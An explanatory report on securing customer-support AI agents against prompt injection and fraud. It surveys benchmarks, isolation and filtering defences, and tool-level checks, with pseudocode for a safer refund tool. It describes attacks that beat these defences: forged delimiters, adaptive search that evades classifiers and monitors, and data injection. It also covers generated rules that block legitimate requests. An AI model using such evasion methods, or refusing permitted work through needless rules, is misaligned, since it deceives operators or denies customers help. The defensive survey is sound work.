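Banks usually verify a caller's identity first, but a verified caller can still ask for something improper. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) contains 107 tests of this and related problems, set at an invented bank with 698 internal policy documents. Four agents handled between 49.5 and 64.5 percent of the attacks safely, and Gemini 3.6 Flash did best. The agents did worst when callers wanted to move other people's money through their own accounts, and none handled more than two of those nine tests safely.

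The rates are preliminary. The researchers ran each test once, and GPT-5.4 Nano both played the caller and graded the conversations. The grading was strict in some ways, because an agent could fail for giving the wrong reason when it passed a case to a human. It may have been too lenient in others, because the researchers had not yet added automatic checks of the agents' actions.

Finding the right rule was a large part of the difficulty. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 64.5 percent when the researchers arranged for its searches to return the relevant policy documents, and 51.0 percent when it had to find them itself. In the IBM tests, the agent already had the whole policy in its context, so those results may understate the problem for a company whose rules fill hundreds of pages.

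Some of the attacks used a request that would have been acceptable on its own. For example, a caller guesses a recovery code, narrowly misses, and then gives the correct one. Another admits that the money in an account is somebody else's payroll, then asks for an ordinary transfer between two accounts in the caller's own name. The agent has to change its answer because of what the caller said earlier. In 17 longer attacks of this kind, the best agent responded safely nine times and the two weakest only four times each.

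These attacks all took place within one conversation, so the agent at least had the evidence in its context. If the customer opens a new chat, that evidence is no longer there. For example, if a phone company's customer admits forgetting the bill in one chat and blames the payment page in the next, the assistant can notice the contradiction only if the company's software has saved the first explanation with the account.

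## Tests of input isolation and filtering

The model in a telephone company's support assistant reads the refund rules, a stranger's review, the customer's saved first explanation and the customer's current message together as text. Input isolation marks or separates the untrusted text, which is meant to help the model treat it as data and not as instructions. A filter is a separate program that tries to recognise an attack and block either the text before the model reads it or the reply before the customer sees it. Both methods appeal to operators largely because they don't require removing any of the assistant's tools.

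### Delimiters and spotlighting

The software marks the start and end of a retrieved review with symbols called delimiters, and the system prompt tells the model never to obey anything between them. But a reviewer who guesses the closing delimiter can type it partway through the review, so that the rest appears to be outside the marked passage.

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) proposed marking the whole text. In a version called datamarking, software inserts a special character between the words, so a review might read "The^router^arrived^late", and the system prompt explains what the character means. The reviewer can no longer place a command outside the marked text by closing the passage early. Spotlighting can also encode the text, for example in Base64, which turns it into a string of letters and digits that a capable model can decode. A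 command in the review then looks nothing like the operator's instructions. However, a weaker model may decode the text wrongly and misreport the review.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google's test of a variant on e-mail. Software inserted a marker every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of each message. This made the model less likely to follow planted commands and mostly preserved the quality of its summaries. But the researchers found that the markers worked mainly by breaking up the command's tokens, rather than by getting the model to treat marked text only as data, as intended. An attacker can therefore look for wording that survives the marking. The researchers also expected the defence to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

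A simpler measure, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model is less likely to disregard the request. At the telephone company, the software would repeat the customer's question after the retrieved passages.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

All these methods rely on the model following a mark or reminder that it reads as ordinary text. Developers can instead train the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, an order of authority among sources of instructions, such as the one in OpenAI's *Model Spec*. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), Wallace and colleagues made the first attempt in 2024. They trained GPT-3.5 on artificial examples in which instructions from three levels of authority conflicted. If a customer tells a model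 trained this way that the telephone company's refund limit is now 200 pounds, the model should keep to the 30-pound limit in the system prompt.

Later work changed both the training and the model. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) lists methods that train models to ignore instructions inside data, a set of hierarchy tasks for reinforcement learning (training by reward), and instructional segment embeddings, which add a signal to each token to show what kind of source it came from. These embeddings resemble the architectural change in *ASIDE*. The 2026 paper on multi-level hierarchies tested such embeddings and found that they mainly changed how readily the model refused, not how accurately it resolved conflicts. This matters to operators because a model that refuses more often looks safer in a test made up only of attacks, but turns away more honest customers.

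The same paper expanded the hierarchy from three levels to five and found a trade-off between general and specialised performance, with neither number of levels clearly better. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) removes the fixed levels and gives each instruction a number. When instructions conflict, the one with the lower number takes precedence, or the later one if the numbers are equal. A single message can contain several ranks, so the telephone company could rank its refund limit above its instruction to be friendly, even though both are in the system prompt. The company's software would have to stop customers from typing the rank markers.

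Researchers disagree about how firmly models keep to these rankings. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) calls the boundary brittle, because a model can give too much weight to a user's request that conflicts with the system prompt. However, it relies on evaluations from 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI has since reported almost no failures in its own tests. The tests also vary in how closely they resemble an assistant's work. *IH-Benchmark* notes that an earlier benchmark, IHEval, supplied the tool calls and their results in advance. Such a test can measure whether a model obeys a command in a tool's output, but not whether it would then issue a refund.

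Training of this kind also depends on accurate role labels, which the plugins studied by Kaya and colleagues often failed to provide.

### StruQ and SecAlign

StruQ, a method from 2024, changes both the input format and the model's training. The application separates the instruction from the data with reserved tokens and strips those tokens from the data so that an attacker can't forge the boundary. This makes StruQ closer to a parameterised query than an ordinary delimiter is. Developers also train the model on examples that hide a command in the data and whose correct answer ignores it, but the model may still obey such a command.

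SecAlign trains a model on pairs of answers to the same input, teaching it to prefer the answer that carries out the legitimate instruction over the one that obeys the planted command. Meta SecAlign applies this method to Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a standard set of attacks succeeded 35 percent of the time against the original Llama model and 5 percent of the time against Meta SecAlign, the trained version. SecAlign also completed more of the benchmark's ordinary tasks, 73 percent compared with 57 percent.

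### Classifiers and other detectors

The usual injection filter is a classifier, a small language model trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. It gives each piece of text a score, and the software blocks anything above a threshold. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector all work this way. Google has not published the design of its commercial filter, Model Armor. Operators can put a classifier in front of almost any model, including one they cannot retrain.

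Other detectors check for changes in the model's behaviour instead of suspicious wording. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the text under test. If the model fails to repeat it, the text has probably changed what the model was doing. MELON runs an agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the same tool results. If the agent still makes one of the same tool calls, something in the results must have prompted the call, and MELON raises an alarm.

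Some filters check the assistant's replies instead of its input. Rewording the text can defeat either kind, as Zhang and colleagues found with replies and Blue41 found with payment references at bunq.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most developers test these defences on a fixed set of existing attacks. Such tests don't measure protection against an attacker who rewrites an attack until it gets past the defence. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks of this kind to test 12 defences against injection and jailbreaking. Most of the papers that introduced the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

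The main automated attack on agents is a search in which one language model writes several candidate texts, software tries each on the defended system, and a second model scores the outcomes from 1 to 10. The first model then writes new versions of the more promising candidates. The search could make up to 800 attempts in each scenario. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker, and held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

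The table gives results on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle e-mail, travel and workplace chat, and some of the text they read contains planted commands. "Tasks completed" is the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro finished with each defence in place.

| Defence | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
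|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. The search succeeded in three quarters of the scenarios, so an operator who relied on the fixed attack alone would wrongly conclude that the model needed no protection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON and PIGuard blocked the fixed attack every time but failed against the search most of the time.

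Much of the problem is that developers build a defence from known attacks and then test it on similar ones. Many of the texts that got through contained nothing hostile and presented the attacker's task as a routine step to complete before the user's request. A classifier could not block them without also blocking a good deal of ordinary business writing.

Training models on separated channels did no better. The reinforcement-learning attacker beat StruQ in every case tested, often by imitating the operator's instructions. However, the attack only had to make the model print a set phrase. The search succeeded against Meta SecAlign in 96 percent of scenarios. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the method provides essentially no protection against adaptive attackers.

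That is true if the question is whether a determined attacker can succeed at all, which the study was designed to measure. An operator also wants to know how much work an attack takes. The median number of attempts before the first success was 14 on the original Llama model and 37 on Meta SecAlign, so the training slowed attacks. A customer who sends 37 strange messages is easier to notice than one who sends 14. But an attacker who knows which model the company uses can practise elsewhere and send only the finished text to the company's chat.

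The results also vary more between models than the paper's summary suggests. Its text gives the search a success rate above 95 percent against both spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, but on GPT-5 Mini the rates were 47 percent against spotlighting and 69 percent against prompt sandwiching. Spotlighting may therefore have helped protect that model somewhat, although a single search can vary a good deal between runs. The researchers expect a search with a larger budget to succeed against GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

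Nasr and colleagues compared human contestants with an automated search in 29 scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. Yet on GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, no more than 2.4 percent of the contestants' entries worked in any of the challenges with published rates. A system can therefore block nearly every attempt and still be compromised by someone. In several of the challenges, entries succeeded more often with a defence than without it, probably because different contestants made the attempts and varied in which challenges they tried and how often.

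These attackers had advantages that a customer lacks. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and the search received the classifiers' confidence scores. None of the scenarios involved customer support, and in the AgentDojo tests the attacks arrived in tool results rather than in the user's message. The success rates therefore show how weak the defences are against attackers with this extra information, but cannot be used to predict what share of attacks on a telephone company's assistant would work.

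### Injection figures for models from 2026

Nasr and colleagues note that training image-recognition models against attacks brought meaningful protection only when developers optimised the attacks during training, and then only against the kinds of attack they had used. OpenAI now does something similar, training its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the resulting model withstood attack. The table shows these results converted to attack success rates, alongside figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, taken from Anthropic's card as quoted by Superalign, a personal blog.

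| Model | Test conditions | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Direct injection by OpenAI's automated attacker | One | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect injection by OpenAI's automated attacker | One | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 indirect attacks from Gray Swan, with safeguards on | 15 per scenario | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a computer screen, safeguards off | One | 17.8% |
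| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a computer screen, safeguards off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a computer screen, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding agent with restricted tools, safeguards on or off | 200 | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra is much harder to attack than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, against which the same Gray Swan attacks had a success rate of 27.0 percent. OpenAI has also retired two of its older injection tests because recent models pass them almost every time. But the number of attempts only partly explains the large gap between the 0.21 and 8.5 percent figures for indirect injection. If each attempt had an independent 0.21 percent chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3 percent of the time. The rest of the gap may exist because Gray Swan's attacks were less like those OpenAI used in training, or because its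 scenarios were harder.

The 8.5 percent also probably understates what an attacker working directly on GPT-6 Astra could achieve. Gray Swan collected those attacks in contests held earlier in 2026, before OpenAI released the model, so they are a fixed set of the kind that Nasr and colleagues criticise.

In these tests, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack as a coding agent, but most attacks eventually succeeded when it operated a computer screen. Repeated attempts helped the attacker, but less than they would have if each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success. In that case, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others. Because the results varied so much by setting and a support assistant does neither kind of work, an operator cannot simply use whichever figure seems closest.

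A developer's summary can also hide a mixed result. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best score yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. But on coding and computer-use safety tests, it scored between two earlier models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that the model is worse at blocking injection than before and that the card reports this quietly under a reassuring headline. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a model can improve on one benchmark and get worse on another.

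New releases do not always improve on earlier ones. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI found in November that resistance to jailbreaking had declined in GPT-6.2 Astra, and the company adjusted when the model refuses high-risk requests. Jailbreaking is a different problem from injection, but an operator that changes models should repeat its own tests of both.

### Why isolation cannot settle a customer's request

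A model that never obeyed planted commands would solve the problem of hostile reviews. The telephone company's assistant could report that a reviewer disliked a router and ignore an instruction in the same review to recommend a rival, because it has no reason to do anything a reviewer wants.

Separating instructions from data does not help the assistant decide which customer requests to grant, because customers are supposed to give it instructions. If a customer writes, "Please refund the late fee, because your payment page was down," the assistant is right to treat the message as an instruction, but it still has to decide whether to refund the fee.

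Ranking the sources helps only if the request conflicts with a rule. The customer who blames the payment page is relying on one of the company's own rules, so an assistant that ranked its sources perfectly would still grant the refund. Similarly, ranked instructions did little against false facts in the experiments by Nakash and colleagues.

Detectors have the same limit. MELON looks for tool calls that the agent would make even if the user had asked for something else. A dishonest customer did ask for the refund, so there is no injected command for MELON to find. OpenAI's 0.01 percent figure for direct injection likewise covers attempts to override higher-ranking instructions, not lies told to get a refund.

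A model may get better at resisting indirect injection but worse at questioning claims of authorisation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection. But Mythos 5.1 also accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. The second result may matter more for a support assistant, since customers may make such claims by saying that a manager has approved something.

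Some input contains both data and a genuine request. A customer may paste in an e-mail, apparently from the telephone company, that promises a 50-pound credit. The assistant should treat the e-mail as data, because anybody could have written it, but the customer's request to honour it is genuine. A support ticket from last week may contain an unresolved request, which the assistant would ignore if it treated the whole ticket as data. The software can label who supplied the text, but the company still needs a record of what it promised and what it has already done.

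### False alarms among 50,000 chats

Filters examine the customer's own message, but nearly all customers are honest, so most of the chats a filter flags may be harmless. Suppose a hypothetical telephone company handles 50,000 chats a day, of which 50 are attacks. If its filter catches 95 percent of the attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other chats, it will flag about 48 attacks and 500 harmless chats each day. The same arithmetic applies to any rare attack.

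On an average day, the filter catches 95 percent of the 50 attacks, or 47.5, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the 49,950 honest chats, or 499.5. Only about 9 percent of the 547 alerts are real, because there are 999 honest chats for every attack. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

Even if the filter caught every attack, the share of alerts that are real would rise only to 9.1 percent. To make half the alerts real, the company would have to cut the rate of false alarms from 1 percent to just under 0.1 percent. It could reduce false alarms by raising the filter's threshold, but the filter would then miss more attacks, and it already misses two or three a day.

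The alerts become even less useful when attackers adapt. If attackers reworded their messages so that the filter caught only 30 percent of them, it would catch 15 attacks a day and still flag about 500 honest customers, so fewer than 3 percent of the alerts would be for real attacks.

The 1 percent also has to apply to whole chats, but vendors may report false alarms per message. If a chat has six customer messages, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the filter would flag nearly 6 percent of legitimate chats, or more than 2,900 a day. The errors would probably cluster in the same chats, making the true figure lower, but the company should ask which rate the vendor is reporting.

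For some products, even a false-alarm rate of 1 percent may be optimistic. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, Protect AI's detector and PIGuard each cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74 to 39 percent. Protect AI's detector sometimes mistook confidential data for an attack and removed it. The drop in completed tasks is not a false-alarm rate, because one mistake can ruin a task with many steps, but a filter that halved the number of customers who got help would be useless. PromptGuard reduced task completion by only two percentage points but stopped hardly any attacks.

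The harm from a false alarm depends on how the company handles flagged chats. If the software ends every one, it turns away about 500 honest customers a day, or more than 180,000 a year. Some honest customers are probably more likely than others to be flagged. A customer who pastes in a suspicious text message to ask whether it is genuine has put an attacker's words into the chat. Someone who has lost an old e-mail account has to ask for much the same thing as the Instagram attackers did. These customers may never find out why they were flagged, and if they try again in similar words, the filter will probably flag them again.

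The company could have staff review the alerts instead. At three minutes each, 547 alerts a day would take about 27 hours, or the work of three or four full-time employees. Reviewers would see roughly ten honest customers for each attacker. People who repeatedly find nothing wrong tend to check less carefully, so the review may catch fewer attacks than the filter did. Staff who see only the chat also cannot tell whether the payment page was down.

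In a flagged chat, the assistant could still answer questions about the bill while the software sends any request for a refund or change of address to a member of staff. An honest customer with a simple question would notice nothing. Someone who needed a refund would wait longer, which is annoying but better than a refusal.

The company can also limit the filter to chats where an attack would be expensive. Suppose 2,000 of the day's chats, including 40 of the 50 attacks, lead to a request for a refund or an account change. With the same error rates, the filter would raise about 58 alerts. Of these, 38 would be real, a high share because attacks are much more common in this group. Staff could review the alerts in about three hours. The other ten attacks, such as attempts to extract the system prompt, would go unscreened. The company could accept that if it had kept the goodwill limit out of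 the prompt.

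## Designs that limit what the assistant can do

Under action restriction, the model can propose an action, but ordinary software outside the model decides whether to carry it out, using the customer's login and the company's records. An attacker can't change either by rewording the request. If a filter misses an attack on the telephone company's assistant, the company loses no money as long as its billing software refuses the refund the attacker wanted. The address check missing from Instagram's recovery tool would have been a restriction of this kind.

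Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose a stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any action with harmful effects. They think general-purpose agents built on current kinds of model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building agents that can do less. A support assistant can't follow the principle fully, because the customer's own message is untrusted and still has to trigger refunds. The company can instead make each action safe to request, so that the customer's wording has little effect on the outcome.

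### The refund and the e-mail change in code

In the telephone company's original refund tool, the model filled in both the account number and the amount. In the safer version below, the model supplies only a charge number from the bill. An arrow marks a point where the software stops.

```
refund_charge(charge_id)                  # the model supplies only charge_id
    account = login_session.account
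    lock account until finished
    charge = billing.find(charge_id)

    if charge does not belong to account          -> refuse
    if charge already has a refund                -> refuse
    if charge.type is not "late fee"              -> send to staff

    if outage_log shows payment page down on charge.due_date
        amount = charge.amount
    else if account had no goodwill refund in the past 12 months
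        amount = min(charge.amount, 30)
    else                                          -> refuse

    if daily_refund_budget cannot cover amount    -> send to staff
    deduct amount from daily_refund_budget
    record the refund and its reason
    credit amount to account
```

The account comes from the login, so naming somebody else's account in the chat has no effect. The amount comes from the bill and the refund rules, so the model cannot request 200 pounds. The money returns to the account as credit, so an attacker cannot redirect it. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) explain in *ToolFence* that an attacker can leave the agent's payment tool and amount unchanged and alter only the recipient. A list of permitted tools would not catch that change.

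A customer gains nothing by falsely blaming the payment page, because the software checks the log of outages. The customer may still get a goodwill refund of 15 pounds, but an honest customer could get the same refund, and neither can get another for a year.

The lock stops a customer from getting the same refund twice by asking for it in two chats at once. Without it, each request could pass the checks before the other was recorded. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a research system that checks an agent's tool calls against formal rules, has a similar safeguard. It records each approved action before the tool runs, so the agent can't repeat a one-time action while its outcome is still unknown.

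Changing an account's e-mail address needs stronger proof of identity than a login, because a thief who has the password could change the address and lock the owner out.

```
request_email_change(new_address)         # the model supplies only new_address
    account = login_session.account
    if account made 3 requests today              -> refuse
    if contact details changed in the past 7 days -> send to staff
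    create a one-time code for this account and new_address, valid 10 minutes
    text the code and new_address to the phone number on file

confirm_email_change(code)                # typed on the account page, not in the chat
    if code is wrong, expired or used             -> refuse
    after 3 wrong codes, cancel the request
    set account.email to the address stored with the code
    tell the old address about the change
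```

This code goes to a contact the company already has on file, unlike Instagram's, so it helps verify who is asking. The assistant can start the change but can't finish it, because the code never enters the model's context. In LEANGUARD, the customer also confirms on a trusted screen outside the chat, and each confirmation is valid only once, for one exact action. Customers who have lost access to both their phone and their email can't use this method and will need help from staff.

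The company can treat the late fee in much the same way. Software reads the fee for the customer's tariff from the price list and inserts it into a fixed sentence. The model chooses the sentence but never writes the number, so neither a forum post nor an insistent customer can change it. The model could still write something false next to it, such as a claim that the company has just halved the fee. Showing the official figure in a separate box would at least let the customer see the contradiction.

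### What each check stops

| Check | Stops | Lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Account taken from the login | Requests for a stranger's refund or records, whether typed or planted | A thief who has the customer's password |
| Model supplies only a charge number | Invented amounts and altered destinations | A refund the customer is entitled to but did not ask for |
| Eligibility computed from records | False outages and forged approvals by a manager | False facts that no record covers, and errors in the records |
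| Code sent to the phone on file | Address changes started by a stranger or by planted text | A thief holding the phone, or an owner tricked into entering the code |
| One refund per charge, one goodwill refund a year | A new chat with a sadder story | The first attempt, and one person with several accounts |
| Daily refund budget | Unlimited losses from a fault nobody has noticed | Losses up to the budget |
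| Fee read from the price list | A false figure in the fixed sentence | False statements elsewhere in the reply |

The annual limit and the daily budget exist because a check on each refund doesn't control the total. If the company only capped single refunds at 30 pounds, ten approved requests would cost it 300 pounds. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of automated workflows, in which every step can pass its own check while the workflow as a whole breaks the policy.

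With a daily budget of 3,000 pounds, the company can pay 200 late-fee refunds before requests start going to staff. An attacker with enough accounts could use up the budget on purpose, and honest customers would then have to wait.

### Patterns that separate decisions from untrusted text

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs for agents and apply them to ten imagined applications. One is a furniture retailer's support chatbot that answers questions about products and opening hours, files returns and cancels orders. Their main concerns for this chatbot are customers who steer it off its subject to get an embarrassing screenshot, and attackers who trick customers into pasting crafted text. They consider text planted in the knowledge base a low risk, assuming that it contains only internal documents. This assumption fails for shops whose chatbots read customers' reviews, as Kaya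 and colleagues found.

A separate classifier could reject messages that are not about furniture. But it makes one decision for the whole message, so an attacker can combine a question about sofas with an unrelated request.

The stricter option is the action-selector pattern. The developers write a list of acceptable requests, the software finds the one closest to the customer's message, and the result goes to the customer without returning to the model. At the telephone company, the list might contain "show my latest bill" and "refund a late fee". Planted text can't redirect the assistant, because the model never reads any. An attacker who manipulates the matching can only trigger another request on the list. The pattern is safe only if each listed action is safe, so the refund would still need its checks. It also blocks any reasonable request the developers didn't foresee.

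Context minimisation keeps more of the conversation's flexibility. In the paper's example, a customer asks for a quote on a new car and tries to talk the chatbot into a large discount. The model first turns the message into a database query for current offers. The software then deletes the message, including the instruction about the discount, from the context before the model writes its reply. This would probably have prevented the one-dollar Chevrolet offer, though a query that allows free text could still carry the instruction. The reply may also fit the question less well, because the model no longer has the customer's wording.

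The other four patterns deal mainly with text from third parties:

- In plan-then-execute, the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside data.
- In map-reduce, a separate model reads each document and returns something too simple to hold a command, such as yes or no.
- The dual LLM pattern has a privileged model that can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads such text but has no tools.
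- In code-then-execute, the privileged model writes its plan as a computer program.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known system of the last kind. Suppose a customer asks the telephone company's assistant to summarise three old support tickets and e-mail the summary. The privileged model reads only this request and writes a short program that fetches the tickets, has the quarantined model summarise them, and sends the result to the customer. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks those tags against the company's policies. A command planted in a ticket could spoil the summary, but it couldn't add a step to the program or, with a suitable policy, change the recipient.

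In its original tests, CaMeL reduced successful attacks to zero for some models, but the share of tasks completed fell by between 3 and 32 percentage points, depending on the model, according to *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Speed may be a bigger obstacle for live chat. In a test by Li and colleagues, who developed ToolFence, CaMeL took almost 13 times as long as an unprotected agent, while ToolFence took 1.6 times as long.

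CaMeL's protection also depends on its tracking and its policies. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested it against attacks that inject false data instead of commands. Some of these use text that imitates the boundaries between records, so that a model extracts the wrong value. The attacks succeeded 49.1 percent of the time with no defence and 25.0 percent with CaMeL's two models but no tracking. Tracking with explicit policies lowered the rate only to 23.1 percent, because the software lost the tags when the quarantined model extracted a value. A strict mode that also tracks indirect influences lowered the rate to zero, but the researchers warn that complete policies are much harder to define for real systems.

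Like input isolation, CaMeL trusts the user's request, which is the main limitation of both for a support assistant. Whether a dishonest customer gets a refund therefore still depends on the refund policy.

### Company policy compiled into checks

Writing such checks by hand takes time, because a large company may have hundreds of pages of rules. IBM's ToolGuard uses language models to write the checks in advance. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, first had a model read an airline's policy, link each rule to the tools it affects, and write example requests that comply with the rule or break it. A model then turned these examples into tests and wrote checking code, which it revised until the code passed the tests or the model reached the limit on attempts. The code runs just before each tool call. If the code blocks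 the call, the agent receives an explanation and can revise its plan.

In a test on 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something forbidden, the agent handled 45.0 percent of attempts correctly without the checks and 68.5 percent with them. The share of tasks it handled correctly in all ten attempts rose from 22.7 to 50.0 percent with the checks, but only to 27.3 percent when the agent was instead reminded of the policy before each action.

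The generated code passed only 75 percent of the tests that the researchers wrote by hand. The best model for linking rules to tools found only 77 percent of the relevant passages, and any rule it misses goes unchecked. Companies can now use ToolGuard through the open-source Agent Lifecycle Toolkit, which added it in January 2026.

In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) later tested IBM's published airline checks with GPT-5.4. With the checks, the agent handled 96.9 percent of forbidden requests correctly, up from 86.5 percent, but completed only 21.2 percent of permitted changes, down from 43.3 percent. It got 19.2 percent of permitted changes right in all four trials with or without the checks, so the checks seem mostly to have blocked tasks that the agent completed only some of the time.

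Yu and colleagues show how generated rules can block legitimate requests. In their first attempt, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools needed for authentication. Another draft rule required the customer's confirmation before using eight tools that only read data, such as one that checks a flight's status. Their compiler, NOMOS, compares each draft rule with the tools' definitions and repairs or rejects those that can't work. It did so for 37 percent of the airline drafts and 13 percent of the retail ones. It can also replay recorded conversations to find rules that refuse legitimate requests. One such rule, from the development stage, would have refused 95.9 percent of the tool calls it applied to in successful conversations.

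With the surviving rules in place, the share of account-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for the shop. The airline agent also completed its tasks more consistently. The 66.3 percent figure is based on a strict reading of the confirmation rule, and a looser reading gives 36.8 percent.

Other results from 2026 suggest that well-fitted checks can make a support agent more useful. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested their system, FORGE, with three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The average success rate rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent on airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent on retail tasks. On the airline tasks, OpenAI's model improved by 14.5 points, while Google's got slightly worse. The typical check took less than a millisecond. In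 *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a similar set of airline checks blocked 33 calls, including 14 cancellations that broke the rules and eight compensation payments of the wrong amount, and the success rate rose by 15 percentage points.

Checks can help in these tests because refusing is often the right answer, and because an agent whose action is refused can try a permitted one. In tests of prompt injection, where the agent mostly has legitimate tasks to finish, the same kind of software usually reduces task completion more. The table includes Progent, which derives its rules from each user's request instead of from a company policy. Its figures come from Yu and colleagues.

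| Design | Test | Attack success, without and with | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, checking where each value came from | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| FORGE, blocking risky actions once the agent has read untrusted text | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.6% | 83.7% → 33.2% |
| NOMOS | AgentDojo banking, Gemma 4 | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
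| Progent | AgentDojo banking, Gemma 4 | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
| LEANGUARD, with permission only to read | DTap direct injection, five Qwen models | 57.9% → 5.9% | 53.1% → 12.5% |

LEANGUARD's large loss in task success comes from the permissions rather than the checking. The researchers gave the agents no permission to change anything, so any task that needed a change was bound to fail. In the telecom tests, where honest customers needed no changes, the agents completed as many tasks as before. In LEANGUARD's customer-service tests, which allowed changes, task success fell only from 72.7 to 70.9 percent.

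With NOMOS or FORGE, the agent fails tasks that require it to act on information it finds by reading. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appears only in the bill. NOMOS blocks payments to accounts that the user has neither named nor paid before, so it stops the real payment as well as the attacker's. The telephone company's assistant never takes a value from a document to issue a refund or change an e-mail address, so it should fail far fewer tasks than an assistant that pays suppliers' invoices.

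### Lies without records, bad advice and rules that need judgement

Suppose the telephone company also waives the late fee for customers who were in hospital. It has no hospital records, so the software can only accept the claim, ask for a document or send the case to staff. One of FORGE's airline rules has a similar weakness. It depends on the customer's reason for cancelling, which the software takes from the conversation, so a lie should get past it.

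Checks written in ordinary code helped only a little in *TACT-Bench*, partly because they used the proposed values, the database and earlier tool results, and could miss violations evident only in the conversation. Still, Hashemi Rad and colleagues found that the code preserved service to honest customers better than a checking model that read everything. A combined score for refusing attackers and serving honest customers rose by 8.6 points with the code and by 2.0 points with the model.

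A checking model may do better if it doesn't accept the customer's word as proof. PolicyGuide takes the customer's choices and consent from the chat, but accepts facts about eligibility only when a tool result confirms them. Kang and colleagues tested it against CRAFT, the simulated attacker that invents facts to fit an airline's policy. CRAFT succeeded in 20.0 percent of attempts against GPT-5.4 alone, 12.5 percent with the team's earlier PolicyGuard and 8.7 percent with PolicyGuide. PolicyGuide costs about 40 cents per conversation, so a company with 50,000 chats a day would pay about $20,000 a day to check them all, or about $800 to check only the 2,000 that lead to a refund or an account change.

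Checks on tool calls do not control what the assistant writes. If planted text makes it recommend a false support number, the customer dials it and no tool is involved. Yu and colleagues exclude rules about what an agent may say from the scope of NOMOS. The few attacks that still succeeded against FORGE worked through the agent's final answer. The telephone company could use software to remove any link or telephone number not on its own list. That would not catch bad advice that contains neither, such as telling a customer to cancel a contract before the free period begins.

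These checks also do not prevent disclosure, because a reply can reveal the system prompt and any document that retrieval permissions allowed into the context.

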